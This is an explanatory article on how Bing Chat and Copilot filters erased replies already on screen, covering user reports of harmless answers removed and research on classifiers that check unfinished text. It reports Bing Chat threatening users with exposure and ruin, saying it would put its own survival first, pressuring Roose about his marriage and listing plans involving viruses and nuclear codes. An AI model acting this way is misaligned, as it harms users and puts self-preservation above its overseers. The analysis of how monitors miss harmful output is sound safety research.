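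Journalists quoted other versions of the message. The chatbot calls him a threat to its "security and privacy" in The Day, to its "integrity and confidentiality" in TIME, and to its "integrity and safety" in Willison's version. Tangermann's *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* quotes the chatbot as saying it would probably put its own survival before his if it had to choose. These are evidently several replies to similar questions, so he received more than one hostile message.

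BigDATAwire's *Has Microsoft’s New Bing ‘Chat Mode’ Already Gone Off the Rails?* (2023) describes the exchange with the most explicit threat, which the Oxford researcher Toby Ord shared on Twitter. Von Hagen suggested that he might be able to shut the chatbot down, then accused it of bluffing. It answered that it could report his IP address, flag him as a cybercriminal, publish his personal information and "ruin your chances of getting a job or a degree". The message that disappeared from Lazar's screen also included threats of exposure and ruin.

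### Screenshots, recordings and summaries

Because a retraction left no trace of the text, users had to capture a reply before it disappeared to prove what it had contained. Taking a screenshot required them to recognise that the text was remarkable and react within seconds, which Thompson and the Tom's Hardware reporter both failed to do. A screen recording required no quick reaction, but the user had to start it in advance, and Thompson began recording only after he had lost an answer. Recordings therefore come mostly from people who expected replies to be deleted, which is another reason not to treat them as a representative sample.

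Captured messages spread quickly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, collected the posts by Lazar and von Hagen and press reports in a single entry about threats from Bing. By then, anyone could read the threat that the canned message had replaced in the user's browser window.

Roose describes three removed replies, Thompson two and Lazar one. Only the reply Lazar describes is public in the chatbot's own words. The other five are known only from witnesses' summaries, and details change between retellings. Roose's column puts the deadly virus in the same deleted message as a plan to persuade an engineer to hand over nuclear codes. In the transcript, the plan to persuade nuclear plant staff appears in a different reply, 14 messages later. The column and transcript could both be right if the chatbot repeated itself, but nobody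 can check. BigDATAwire then described two removals instead of three and placed the banks and nuclear plants before the virus.

Screenshots have a different weakness. They show that text was on the screen at one moment, but not that it stayed there. A reply is certain to have survived only if something later in the conversation appears below it. Roose's transcript meets this condition for the declarations of love, since he kept answering them. The threat to ruin von Hagen's prospects is the last message quoted from its exchange, so it may not have survived. The insult to Thompson also comes last in his account, but he reported two other erasures in the same article and would probably have mentioned a third.

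Screenshots can also be forged, since anyone can alter the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it. The Washington Post, whose article The Day carried, warned that it could not independently verify some of the screenshots it described. Willison thought another user's screenshots of a quarrel with Bing were probably genuine, because they resembled many other examples and the user had an ordinary posting history. The accounts of vanishing replies support each other more strongly, because Roose, Thompson and Lazar each saw it happen separately and their canned messages share distinctive phrases. Thompson and Roose also had their conversations at nearly the same time, so they had little chance to copy each other.

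### What was removed and what stood

"Stood" in this table means that the text is known to have stayed on screen, or that nobody who published it reported a removal.

| Conversation | Removed | How the removed text survives | Stood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roose | A list of destructive acts; a deadly virus, killings and nuclear codes; persuading bank and nuclear plant staff | Summaries | A second list of destructive acts; the claim that it could hack any system; declarations of love; attacks on his marriage |
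| Thompson | Revenge on von Hagen; about 50 lines of dialogue between Sydney and Venom | Summaries; he also has a recording of the dialogue | Venom's possible revenge on Liu; insults to Thompson; a threat to block and report him |
| Lazar | A threat to blackmail, hack, expose and ruin him | Screen recording | Possibly a death threat |
| Von Hagen | None reported | – | Refusal to rule out harming him; a threat to expose him and ruin his prospects |
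| Tom's Hardware | An answer about Liu and von Hagen; a threat to make Liu regret it | Summaries | The same two names on a second request; a statement that it could "harm them back in retaliation" |
| Associated Press | A "toxic answer" | Description only | A comparison with Hitler; insults about the reporter's looks; a claim to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder |

The Associated Press row comes from the story in the Arizona Daily Star. That story describes the chatbot's hostility at length but mentions only one answer disappearing.

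### Named harms, hostility and manipulation

The Tom's Hardware reporter concluded that some function was removing "references to harm or violence". More specifically, the filter seems to have caught explicit mentions of physical or criminal harm but missed manipulation and hostility. The table gives this reading a good deal of support. The removed replies involved viruses, killings, nuclear codes and revenge, while those involving love, insults and the attempt to break up a marriage were not removed.

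The love messages also show why a filter might miss manipulation. A reply in which a chatbot tells a user that he loves it is odd on its own but contains nothing explicitly harmful. It becomes disturbing because Roose had already said that he was married, that he was not in love with the chatbot and that he wanted to change the subject. A classifier that processed only the latest reply would not have had that context.

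The filter missed Bing Chat's manipulation of Roose, but it did delete a reply about manipulating people. That reply, the third deleted from his conversation, described tricking employees into giving up secrets and mentioned banks and nuclear plants.

Naming a crime may have made removal more likely, but it did not guarantee it. The clearest evidence is the second list of destructive acts, which stayed on the screen even though it named hacking, malware and scams, all crimes in most countries. The boast about hacking any system on the internet also stayed.

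It is less clear why the filter deleted Lazar's message. The message was hostile to the user, so the filter did sometimes delete hostile messages. But it also named blackmail and hacking, and the filter may have reacted to those words or to the crimes they describe. The threat to von Hagen also mentioned exposure and ruin, but not blackmail. If it really stayed on the screen, the crimes named in Lazar's message could explain why the filter treated the two differently. But these are only two messages from separate conversations, and Microsoft was updating the product during the same days.

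Two removals don't fit this interpretation well. The first answer the Tom's Hardware reporter lost had, as far as he saw, only identified the researchers who had "harmed" the chatbot, though it may have been about to go further. The message about the king of Spain disappeared after the chatbot's tone turned angry, and Dazed reports no crime or violence in it.

The summaries probably make the pattern look cleaner than it was. Roose's first two both use the word "including", so the deleted lists may also have contained trivial or merely rude items. Someone who sees a dozen items flash past will remember the most alarming ones, such as the nuclear codes, so the harms named in the removed column partly reflect what people noticed. The text that stayed survives mostly in exact quotations, which include the dull parts. The reading describes a tendency. Most of the removed text that anyone could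 describe involved a serious harm, but plenty of text about serious harms stayed.

### The chatbot's explanation of a "safety override"

After the third removal, Roose asked the chatbot which line of its reply had triggered "a safety override". It replied that it did not know, then explained at some length what a safety override was. It wrote that rules defined by OpenAI and Microsoft activated the override, and that a system that monitored and filtered its output enforced it.

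Roose had supplied the term himself, and the chatbot took most of its definition from the hidden instructions that von Hagen had extracted and Willison had published, though the answer sounds like inside information. Part of it also agrees with what Microsoft had told Semafor. The chatbot wrote that the override stops text that could hurt someone "physically, emotionally, financially, or creates a condition to rationalize harmful content". Those 11 words and the next three, "or to manipulate", also appear in the instructions, which then have "Sydney" where the chatbot's answer has "you".

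The passage in the instructions is about how the model should handle users' requests for harmful content, for example by doing a similar but harmless task instead. It does not mention a classifier or deletion. The chatbot had turned a rule about its own behaviour into a description of a separate system. It may have taken the wording from its metaprompt or from a web search, since the leaked rules were already online, but it would not have learned how the filter worked from either.

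Bing Chat's explanations also changed with the question. When Roose asked to see the first deleted answer, it said that showing it would be against its rules. When he asked why it had stopped answering the second time, it said it had felt uncomfortable. It described a safety override only after he mentioned one. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compares this behaviour to improvised comedy, where an actor accepts whatever premise a partner offers and builds on it. He argues that the hidden rules, the earlier messages and ordinary internet conversation can explain every reply in the transcript. This sweeping claim fits the explanations of the deletions well, but the canned messages are an exception if a separate program inserted them.

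The chatbot may not have had access to the deleted text. When Roose asked it to repeat its answer about hacking, it insisted that it had never said how it would do it, although he had just watched it begin to explain. Thompson's requests produced only general remarks, such as that the erased answer was a "hypothetical scenario", which it could have guessed from his question. It didn't mention any detail in either conversation that it could have learned only from the missing reply. The simplest explanation is that the server replaced the original reply with the canned message in the conversation history, so the model could no longer read the text it was being asked about.

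## User reports of harmless answers removed

Roose and Thompson were testing the chatbot's limits, and most of the replies they lost described serious harm. Other users lost text during ordinary tasks, such as asking for a story or looking up a word. Their reports, which date from 2023 to 2026, are shorter and harder to check than Roose's transcript, and few preserve the deleted text.

### A short story and a paragraph about frogs

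Two Bing Chat users discussed disappearing replies on an internet forum. One had asked for a short story. About halfway through, several hundred words disappeared, and the chatbot would no longer discuss the topic. The user had not been reading the story as it appeared, so they did not know what had caused the deletion, and they could not reproduce it.

Nobody can tell whether that story was harmless, because the user had not read it. The report is better evidence of how much text a user could lose. At the speed assumed earlier, 80 characters a second, a 400-word text takes 30 seconds to appear. If Bing's filter had worked within Azure's window of 1,000 characters, the passage that triggered it would have begun in the last 167 words, and the 233 words before that would have been acceptable. But Bing's window may have been longer, or the story as a whole may have triggered the classifier.

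The second user had seen this happen many times and was thinking of recording their screen. They did academic work on sentience and had asked how researchers described the behaviour of pithed frogs in terms of agency. A pithed frog's brain has been destroyed, but its spinal cord can still produce movements that look purposeful, such as wiping an irritant off the skin. Bing Chat was partway through a paragraph that the user remembered as being about unconscious intentions when something in the text set off the filter and the whole conversation ended. The user offered this as an example of the same problem but did not say outright that the paragraph vanished.

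They also had a theory about the cause. When someone asked the chatbot directly whether it was sentient, the conversation ended at once. In longer conversations the chatbot sometimes wrote about its feelings, but then its latest reply disappeared and often the chat closed too. A classifier that flags a chatbot's talk about its own mind could easily flag a paragraph about a frog's mind, because the two share much of their vocabulary. If so, the frog paragraph was a false positive.

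From these experiences, the user inferred that one program wrote the replies and another checked them after a delay. A reply could begin acceptably and break a rule only after its early part was on the screen, either through a particular word or through the meaning of the whole text. This inference matches what Microsoft told Semafor, though the user may have known of that statement. The vanishing text also supports the inference independently, since a language model can only add words and other software has to remove them.

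In the mid-February 2023 accounts from Semafor's reporter and Roose, the conversation stayed open after Bing Chat retracted a reply. The forum user often lost both the reply and the conversation, which suggests that they were using a later version with stricter rules.

### New limits on talk about the chatbot itself

Microsoft tightened those rules within days of Roose's column. *I am Sydney*, a blog post of 18 February 2023 by a user who had gained access three days earlier, describes the change. At first the blogger could discuss the chatbot's identity with it at length. Then Microsoft capped the length of chats, and a filter started replacing any reply in which the chatbot talked about itself. The replacement message began "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation" and thanked the user for their patience. The blogger received it after asking how the chatbot distinguished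 its own messages from the user's.

On 22 February, a Bloomberg reporter received the same text, word for word, instead of an answer when she clicked on a question Bing had suggested, about how it felt about being a search engine. Until then, she had only thanked the chatbot for being so cheerful and eager to help, according to her article as carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

Her question about the name Sydney also ended a chat, though it was just as mild. She had asked only to use Sydney as a pretend name, and understood that she was talking to Bing.

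The new limits also affected people with no interest in the chatbot's personality. In *Conversation Stoppers*, a post on Microsoft's forum, DaleRoss (2023) complained that the question "Can you explain the new Bing Chat feature?" had ended a conversation. DaleRoss already knew the answer and wanted to make a video showing how useful the product was. The question also used up one of the six turns Microsoft then allowed per session.

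Bloomberg linked the shutdowns to prompts that mentioned "feelings" or "Sydney", but a list of banned words does not explain everything users saw. Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* describes a Reddit user who wrote to the chatbot, "Please give us a sign that you're still there, Sydney." The chatbot cheerfully offered a blog post on that theme and used the name "Sydney" in its reply. The restriction may have depended on the meaning of the whole message, or Microsoft may have changed it between the two conversations.

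None of these people describes text disappearing, so the shutdowns are not clear cases of retraction. The blogger said that a filter replaced the reply, which could mean that the server deleted it from the screen or swapped the text before sending it. The model may also have written the refusal itself. The canned messages in Roose's transcript had no emoji and used "I am sorry", while this refusal ended with a folded-hands emoji and used "I'm sorry", as the chatbot's own replies did. Microsoft could have imitated the chatbot's style in a fixed notice or told the model in the metaprompt to use those exact sentences. The blank responses to the Bloomberg reporter's next message look more like a closed conversation or a withheld reply than a refusal by the model, which would normally contain text.

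In statements to Bloomberg and Gizmodo, Microsoft did not confirm that particular subjects ended a chat. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had updated the service several times and would keep adjusting its "techniques and limits". The statement to Gizmodo covered only the history of the code name Sydney.

Still, the range of forbidden subjects had clearly grown. On 14 February Roose could read and keep long replies in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and wrote about its feelings. Eight days later, a polite question about its name or its feelings could end the conversation. A rule that broad was bound to block harmless questions, because people often ask a chatbot about itself to learn how it works.

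### A slang definition in Copilot

The deletions continued after Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot, and the best-documented removal of a harmless answer came after the change. A Reddit user asked Copilot what "gyatt" meant, and Copilot answered, then deleted its reply. 404 Media published the deleted text.

Copilot answered that the word expresses excitement or admiration, most often at the sight of a large bottom, and can also be a noun for one. The text disappeared when the answer reached the word's use as a hashtag. The definition is slightly rude but no more explicit than a slang dictionary entry.

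The case most likely dates from February 2024. On 14 February, Windows Report's *Another Copilot bug reported, it retracts responses to inappropriate questions* (2024) described a Reddit post about Copilot answering a question and withdrawing the answer within seconds. The article did not repeat the question, so it may have described a different post, but the behaviour and the source match.

The deleted text survives, so its length puts an upper limit on the detection delay. The quoted answer is about 370 characters long. If it is complete, the delay was no longer than that, well under the 1,000 characters Microsoft allows for on Azure. If the filter reacted to the first mention of a bottom, about 165 characters in, the delay was roughly 200 characters. If it reacted to the last few words, there was almost no delay.

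Windows Report tried similar questions in the version of Copilot built into Windows 11 and saw the same thing. Copilot refused more obviously offensive or controversial questions without starting an answer. The software therefore detected some subjects from the question alone and others only once an answer was under way, which is consistent with separate checks on the user's message and the reply. ChatGPT answered most of the questions that Copilot had refused or retracted, in a few cases showing the answer with a notice that it might violate ChatGPT's content policy.

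In the same month, Copilot showed users replies much worse than a slang definition. According to Fortune (2024), it told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't "care if you live or die", and it gave the data scientist Colin Fraser mixed messages about suicide. Microsoft said that users had deliberately tried to fool Copilot. Still, these replies stayed on screen long enough for people to share them, so the filter was missing harmful replies while removing harmless ones. A stricter threshold might have caught these replies, but it would also have removed more definitions.

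### Copilot complaints from 2025 and 2026

Later complaints about Copilot are plentiful, but few of them clearly describe a retraction.

The closest report is in *Why copilot says I'm afraid I can't talk about that topic* (2025), a thread on a Microsoft support forum. On 10 May 2025, a user who did research for the entertainment industry wrote that they had asked for a synopsis of *Bedroom Eyes*, an erotic thriller from 1984. Copilot agreed and started to write it, then apologised that it could not talk about that. The user does not say whether the beginning of the synopsis stayed on the screen. If it disappeared, this was a retraction like the one in the slang case; otherwise, the model may simply have switched to a refusal partway through.

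The replies in the thread did not help. A volunteer adviser passed on another volunteer's guess that Microsoft had banned certain keywords. Someone else posted a list of restricted subjects, including tax advice and search-engine tricks. That post ends in a fragment of code containing OpenAI's initials, so its author probably pasted the explanation from ChatGPT, which had no access to information about how Copilot's filter worked.

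In *Copilot Regression*, Petersen (2026) complained in February 2026 that Copilot would no longer answer neutral questions about mental health, sexual health or medical procedures. She needed the information to write accurate content warnings for a book she was publishing. She describes refusals and doesn't mention deleted text, but her complaint is still relevant to false positives because she wanted the information to protect readers.

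A report from June 2026 describes a problem much more like Bing Chat's in 2023, but with a different cause. Connell (2026) wrote in *Copilot Immediately Deletes Responses Before Throwing Up, "Something Went Wrong," Error* that Copilot's replies vanished after it finished writing them. He was using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, and it happened on every device he tried. A forum moderator on Microsoft's staff first attributed the problem to a configuration change that affected authorisation. The next day, the moderator reported that Microsoft had traced it to a fault in new code and fixed it.

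A bug made Connell's replies disappear, so a vanished reply does not by itself show that a filter acted. The message that replaces it is a better clue. Connell saw a general error notice, while the canned messages of 2023 and the one in the slang case referred to the topic. The filter probably did remove the forum user's short story, since the message that followed it also referred to the topic.

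### Stopping a reply compared with erasing it

In March 2026, users of Google's AI Studio, a website where developers try out the company's Gemini models, complained that its filter had started removing whole replies, as Bing Chat's did. The user who opened the thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* had written fiction on the site for more than a year. Previously, the filter had stopped a reply partway and left the text above that point on the screen. Now the whole reply vanished and the words "Content blocked" took its place. Another thread, *New Censorship in Google AI Studio*, describes the same change. A Google representative replied that they had not seen it and asked for a screen recording.

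Users preferred the old behaviour because they could keep the acceptable part of a scene and continue from there. One posted a fantasy story that broke off mid-word after several hundred words. The story also shows the drawback of the old behaviour, because the surviving text includes two hacked-up corpses and a badly wounded fighter, which may be what triggered the filter.

The writers described the old filter as stopping at the violation, but with a detection delay it cannot do that. It stops where the text has got to when the flag arrives. Suppose a model writes 80 characters a second, and an objectionable passage begins 1,800 characters (300 words) into a reply. The flag arrives 600 characters later, when 400 words are on the screen. The product could then do one of three things:

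| Response to the flag | Acceptable text the user keeps | Objectionable text the user keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the reply | 300 words | 100 words |
| Erase the reply | none | none |
| Cut back to the start of the passage | 300 words | none |

In every case the passage is on the screen for 7.5 seconds before the flag arrives, so a screen recording would capture it. But someone reading from the top at 240 words a minute has read only 120 words by then. If the reply stops but stays on the screen, that person will reach the passage 45 seconds after the filter flagged it. Erasing the reply prevents this, so it protects an ordinary reader better than stopping does when the problem is near the end of a long reply.

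Stopping a reply partway also leaves the objectionable passage in the conversation, where the model may build on it in its next reply. After Bing's retractions, the chatbot seemed to have no access to the deleted text.

When the filter erases a reply, the user loses the text whether or not the flag was correct. Erasing is better than stopping the reply and leaving its text on screen only if the harm from leaving it there, multiplied by the share of flags that are correct, is greater than the value of the lost text. If one flag in five is correct, the harm has to be more than five times as great as the loss. That could easily be true of instructions for making a weapon, but it is hard to see how it could be true of a rude word in a definition.

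The table's third option seems to give the user the advantages of the first two, and Azure's asynchronous filter already reports which characters it has flagged. But the option works only when the problem has a definite beginning. Sometimes a classifier flags a whole story because of how it ends, which leaves no obvious place to cut.

Erasing replies also causes problems that the table does not show. A writer in the AI Studio thread lost all five attempts at one text, and each attempt used up part of a usage quota. Erasing also makes the cause harder to find. When a reply only stops, the user can guess the cause from the last few lines, but the AI Studio users had to record their screens to find it. One user who did so found that a scene about removing a slave's electronic collar had vanished just after the character realised he was free. The writer saw nothing in it to censor, but admitted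 to "walking a fine line" with the story.

### Why complaints cannot give an error rate

The AI Studio thread had 322 replies by 20 November 2026. That shows considerable annoyance, but several users posted repeatedly, so fewer than 322 people took part. The total also doesn't measure how many errors occurred. Users who lose an answer have more reason to visit a forum than those whose answers arrive normally, and some never notice the loss, as with anyone who looked away from Bing Chat while the filter deleted an answer.

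Filters also remove replies that users consider harmless. In *Content blocked bug*, another AI Studio thread, a user proposed counting a deletion as a false positive if the same request goes through on the second attempt. A successful second attempt shows that the request was acceptable, but not that the deleted reply was, because the model writes something different each time. The first version of a fight scene might be bloodier than the second. Someone would have to read the deleted reply to know whether it was harmless, and the text is usually gone.

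A reason from the classifier would help users, and the software can supply one. According to Google's developer documentation, a blocked Gemini reply arrives without any content but with a field indicating why the model stopped. The people in the AI Studio threads saw only a short notice, and Bing Chat's canned messages gave no reason either. The model cannot supply the missing reason. When an AI Studio user asked what had gone wrong, Gemini replied that the text was fine and that the cause was a network or platform problem. This reply appeared directly beneath a notice that the content had been blocked.

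Forum evidence can also disappear. In June 2024 a user of a Microsoft forum called Copilot "wildly oversensitive" and listed examples. *Microsoft Copilot issues* (2024) now has a moderator's note in place of the examples, saying that political content has been removed. The user protested that they had been entirely objective, but readers can no longer check that claim against the examples.

Even a complete collection of complaints would not be enough to calculate the filter's false positive rate, because that rate is the number of harmless replies removed divided by the number of all harmless replies, including those nobody wrote about. Suppose Bing Chat produced 10 million harmless replies in a month. If the filter wrongly removed one in 10,000, it would have removed 1,000 of them. If it removed one in 100, it would have removed 100,000. The few cases that reached forums and the press are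 compatible with either rate.

The share of removed replies that were harmless would matter more for the choice between stopping a reply and erasing it. Complaints can't be used to estimate that share either, because people whose harmful replies vanished had less reason to complain. Only Microsoft had access to all the replies, including the deleted ones. To estimate both rates, reviewers would need to label a random sample of them without knowing which ones the filter had removed.

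## Experiments on classifiers that read unfinished text

Only Microsoft could have calculated how often Bing's filter was wrong, but since 2025 several research teams have built classifiers that check a reply while a model is still writing it, and have published their error rates. These classifiers do the same job as Bing's filter, so their results help show which of its mistakes were hard to avoid.

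### Why half a reply is harder to judge

A classifier that checks a reply as it streams has to judge it without seeing the words that come next. *FreoStream* (2026) describes this as a limitation of all such classifiers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could become a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. A reply can also open with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway.

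Streaming adds two kinds of error to a classifier's usual ones. The classifier can flag the opening of a reply that would have stayed harmless, or it can flag a harmful reply too late, as happened with the threat in Lazar's recording.

A classifier that works well on complete replies can do much worse on unfinished ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained four ordinary language models to label complete replies as harmful or harmless, then ran them on replies in progress, checking again after every new token. The largest model wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of harmless replies when it read them whole and 36.8 percent when it checked them after every token. For the other three, the rate rose from 2–3 percent to 9–21 percent.

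In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in existing classifiers. They checked each reply sentence by sentence and counted a harmless reply as a false positive if the classifier flagged it at any point. On their own test set, three classifiers designed for complete replies flagged 45 to 59 percent of the harmless replies. On XSTest, an older set built around questions that sound dangerous but are not, the same three flagged 5 to 15 percent. The gap may be partly because the newer set includes the model's reasoning before its answer, where a model may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it.

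Some of Bing Chat's classifiers came from ordinary Bing search, where they presumably read complete text. If Microsoft ran them on half-written replies without retraining them, it probably had the same trouble.

### Labelling the point where harm begins

The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on fragments, but each fragment then needs a label, and people often disagree about the exact word at which a reply becomes harmful. The research teams avoided this problem in different ways.

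Li and colleagues collected about 29,000 pairs of user messages and replies. A language model labelled each sentence, and a program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful words. The word marking is crude, since it includes every noun in a harmful sentence, but the sentence labels showed that fewer than half the sentences in a typical harmful reply were harmful.

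Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, located the starting point by experiment. Their procedure for a reply already known to be harmful was:

1. Cut the reply off after each token and have several language models continue it from there.
2. Run a classifier for complete replies on every continuation.
3. If at least 85 percent of the continuations are unsafe or doubtful, ask another large model whether the text so far is already unsafe.
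4. Take the first token that passes both tests as the start of the harm, and label everything from there on as harmful.

The third step is there because language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) deliberately omitted this step in *Predict, Don't React*. They generated 16 continuations of each fragment, four from each of four models, and used the average harm score as the label, so their classifier learns to predict harm that hasn't appeared yet. It should give "To build a bomb, first you must" a high score, although the text contains no instructions. A filter that uses these predictions can stop a reply before the harmful part appears, but it will also stop some replies for things the model would never have written.

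Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a simpler approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They had a language model write examples of permitted and forbidden content from a list of rules, which they call a constitution. They gave every fragment of a reply the same label as the complete reply.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described a problem that can arise with that approach in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Suppose two replies share a harmless opening and only one of them later turns harmful. The opening then carries both labels, so training pushes the classifier towards estimating a 50 percent chance of harm for harmless text. For one of their newer classifiers, they changed the training so that errors count most where the classifier is most confident of harm. The classifier then receives no penalty for rating the shared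 opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

### Judging the question instead of the answer

Lenin and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such classifiers, found a flaw in their first training set that ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed. Only 2.2 percent of the harmful replies had any harmless text before the harm began, so a classifier could do well by looking at the user's message and ignoring the reply.

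One experiment tested a classifier on 332 pairs of replies written for the purpose. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The classifier handled only 13.9 percent of the pairs correctly. It flagged both replies in 45.8 percent of pairs and neither in 40.4 percent. On the harmful replies, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm started, but this is weak evidence of early detection because the classifier also flagged many of the safe replies.

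The team then trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 more replies, again with a safe and a harmful answer to each message, and averaged the two versions. False positives on six public test sets fell by 38 percent. The team released an average as a compromise. In an earlier round, the retrained copy alone had caught 72.6 percent of the harm that began mid-reply, compared with 47.6 percent for the average, but had done worse on the public tests.

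This kind of false positive could explain the deleted Holocaust answer, since the question named a sensitive subject, but only if the server checked the reply infrequently. A classifier that reacts to the question tends to flag the reply within its first few words, and Semafor's reporter saw an answer under way before it vanished. Otherwise, the reply itself triggered Bing's filter.

### How early, and how accurately

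The results below come from different collections of replies, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. The row for Zhao and colleagues uses measurements by Kavumba and colleagues, who tested both classifiers on the same material.

| Classifier | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 97.2% | 2.3% | After 18% of the reply, on average |
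| Zhao and colleagues | 92.1% | 4.6% | 89.9% by the end of the first harmful sentence |
| Kavumba and colleagues | 95.1% | 4.5% | 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence |
| Yu and colleagues | 90.5% within two sentences | 7.4% | See previous column |
| Lenin and colleagues | 80.5% | 14.3% | 47.6% of harm that began mid-reply (earlier version) |

The harmful replies that Li and colleagues collected average about 416 words, so 18 percent of that is roughly 75 words. Their classifier stopped half of the harmful replies within the first tenth of their length. It must have judged more than the question, because about 37 percent of the harmless replies in the data answered harmful messages, yet it flagged only 2.3 percent of harmless replies overall. However, many of those answers were probably refusals, which are easy to recognise from their first few words.

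The timing figures for Zhao and for Kavumba come from 813 harmful replies in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. Both classifiers missed more replies than they caught late. Zhao's missed 7.9 percent and caught 2.2 percent late. But in 91 percent of the replies the marked sentence was the first one, so the test is weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle a story that turns harmful after 300 words.

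Early detection rates depend heavily on the test set. Yu and colleagues ran the streaming classifier from Zhao's team on two public collections. After one sentence of each reply, it caught 77 percent of the harmful replies in one collection and 34 percent in the other.

Classifiers are somewhat less accurate when they read only part of the text. Zhao and colleagues built one version of their classifier for complete replies and another for streaming. The streaming version scored about two points lower on F1, a measure out of 100 that drops when a classifier misses harmful text or flags harmless text. On replies that included the model's reasoning, the streaming version detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases.

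Sharma and colleagues also examined what a user would have seen before the classifier flagged a reply. They took 10,000 replies to people seeking chemical-weapons information and cut off each blocked reply where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17 percent, the text before the cutoff was already harmful.

An earlier test by the same researchers found a different cause of delay. The classifier worked, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens, or about 500 characters, after the flag, which made it seem that one participant had defeated the safeguards completely. Bing's detection delay would likewise have depended on both how quickly the classifier raised a flag and how quickly the server acted on it.

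The test labels are imperfect. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by one version of their classifier and concluded that the test set had the wrong label in 19 percent of them. They found that 18 percent involved a disagreement about policy, and they counted some cases in both groups.

### Many checks on one reply

A small error rate per check can become a large one per reply. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags harmless text in 0.1 percent of checks and checks each reply 50 times. If the checks were independent, 4.9 percent of harmless replies would be flagged at least once (1 − 0.999^50). With a check after each token of a 500-token reply, the figure would be 39 percent. To keep false positives at 0.1 percent per reply over 50 checks, the classifier could wrongly flag harmless text only once in 50,000 checks.

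Extra checks can only increase the share of replies flagged, both harmful and harmless, because a single flag is enough to stop a reply. Researchers score streaming classifiers by the same rule. For example, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any time.

*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) proves this for software that detects AI-generated video as it streams, and gives a remedy that would also work for text. The developer records the highest score that each harmless item in a sample reaches, and sets the threshold so that only an acceptable share of those peaks exceed it. The false-positive rate then stays at that level no matter how many checks the system makes, provided the items in use resemble those in the sample.

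Real checks are far from independent, because each one covers almost all the text the previous one covered. If the classifier checks every 10 tokens, the fiftieth check covers 500 tokens and shares 490 of them with the forty-ninth. A harmless reply about a massacre may come close to the threshold at every check, while a reply about train times never does. If the checks always agreed, 50 of them would flag no more replies than one would, so the true figure in the example is between 0.1 and 4.9 percent. Lenin and colleagues found evidence of a shared cause. In one version of their classifier, 37 percent of false positives came within the first three tokens, before the reply had any real content.

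Many designers require more than one flag before the filter acts. The streaming classifier from Zhao's team acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. If false flags were independent from one check to the next, that rule would cut the share of harmless replies stopped in the example from 4.9 percent to about 0.005 percent. Correlation between false flags removes most of this benefit. If a false flag had an even chance of recurring at the next check, a single-flag rule would stop about 2.5 percent of harmless replies and a two-flag rule about 1.2 percent.

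Waiting for a second flag adds about four characters of delay if the classifier checks every token. If it checks every 400 characters, the wait adds at least five seconds at the streaming speed assumed earlier, 80 characters a second. The delay is longer if the classifier sometimes misses harmful text. If each check on a harmful passage has an independent 80 percent chance of flagging it, the first flag takes 1.25 checks on average, and getting two flags in a row takes 2.8. At 400 characters per check, requiring the second flag raises the average delay from 500 characters to about 1,100.

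A short reply may end before the classifier has flagged enough tokens to stop it. Lenin and colleagues therefore stop the reply after a single token if its estimated probability of harm is at least 97.5 percent, and otherwise require two consecutive tokens at 70 percent or more. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over recent tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag.

Li and colleagues count flagged tokens anywhere in the reply and stop at a preset total. Raising that total towards ten increased the share of flags that were correct from about 84 to 98 percent, but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from about 99 to 91 percent.

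### From test sets to ordinary conversations

Nearly half the replies in the test data were harmful. In a consumer product, where harmful replies would be much rarer, a much larger share of the classifier's flags would be wrong. Suppose only one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 97.2 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it would correctly flag 97 and wrongly flag about 2,300, so only about one flag in 24 would be correct. By the reasoning in the previous section, erasing the flagged replies would be worthwhile only if leaving a harmful reply on the screen did about 24 times as much damage as losing a harmless one.

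Test sets contain many deliberately difficult cases, whereas most real conversations are far from the threshold. Anthropic has published figures for real traffic. The first system that Sharma and colleagues tested was deliberately strict and refused about 44 percent of it, too much for a commercial product. Their improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues ran a later system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026, and it flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, which would be 5,000 out of 10 million replies.

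These low rates are for filters that detect a narrow range of weapons information. Bing's filter also had to cover violence, hate and self-harm, which come up far more often in ordinary writing, including history homework and crime fiction.

### What the checking costs

The easiest approach is to have an existing classifier reread the whole reply at each check, but this takes a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues simulated it with a check every 32 tokens. For a 640-token reply, the classifier runs 20 times and reads 6,720 tokens in total, more than ten times the length of the reply. Their streaming version keeps its intermediate results and processes each token once, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the reply's length.

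Such a classifier can also be small. Lenin and colleagues report that theirs can check 64 replies at once on a single data-centre chip, at up to about 42 tokens a second each, which is twice the streaming speed assumed for Bing.

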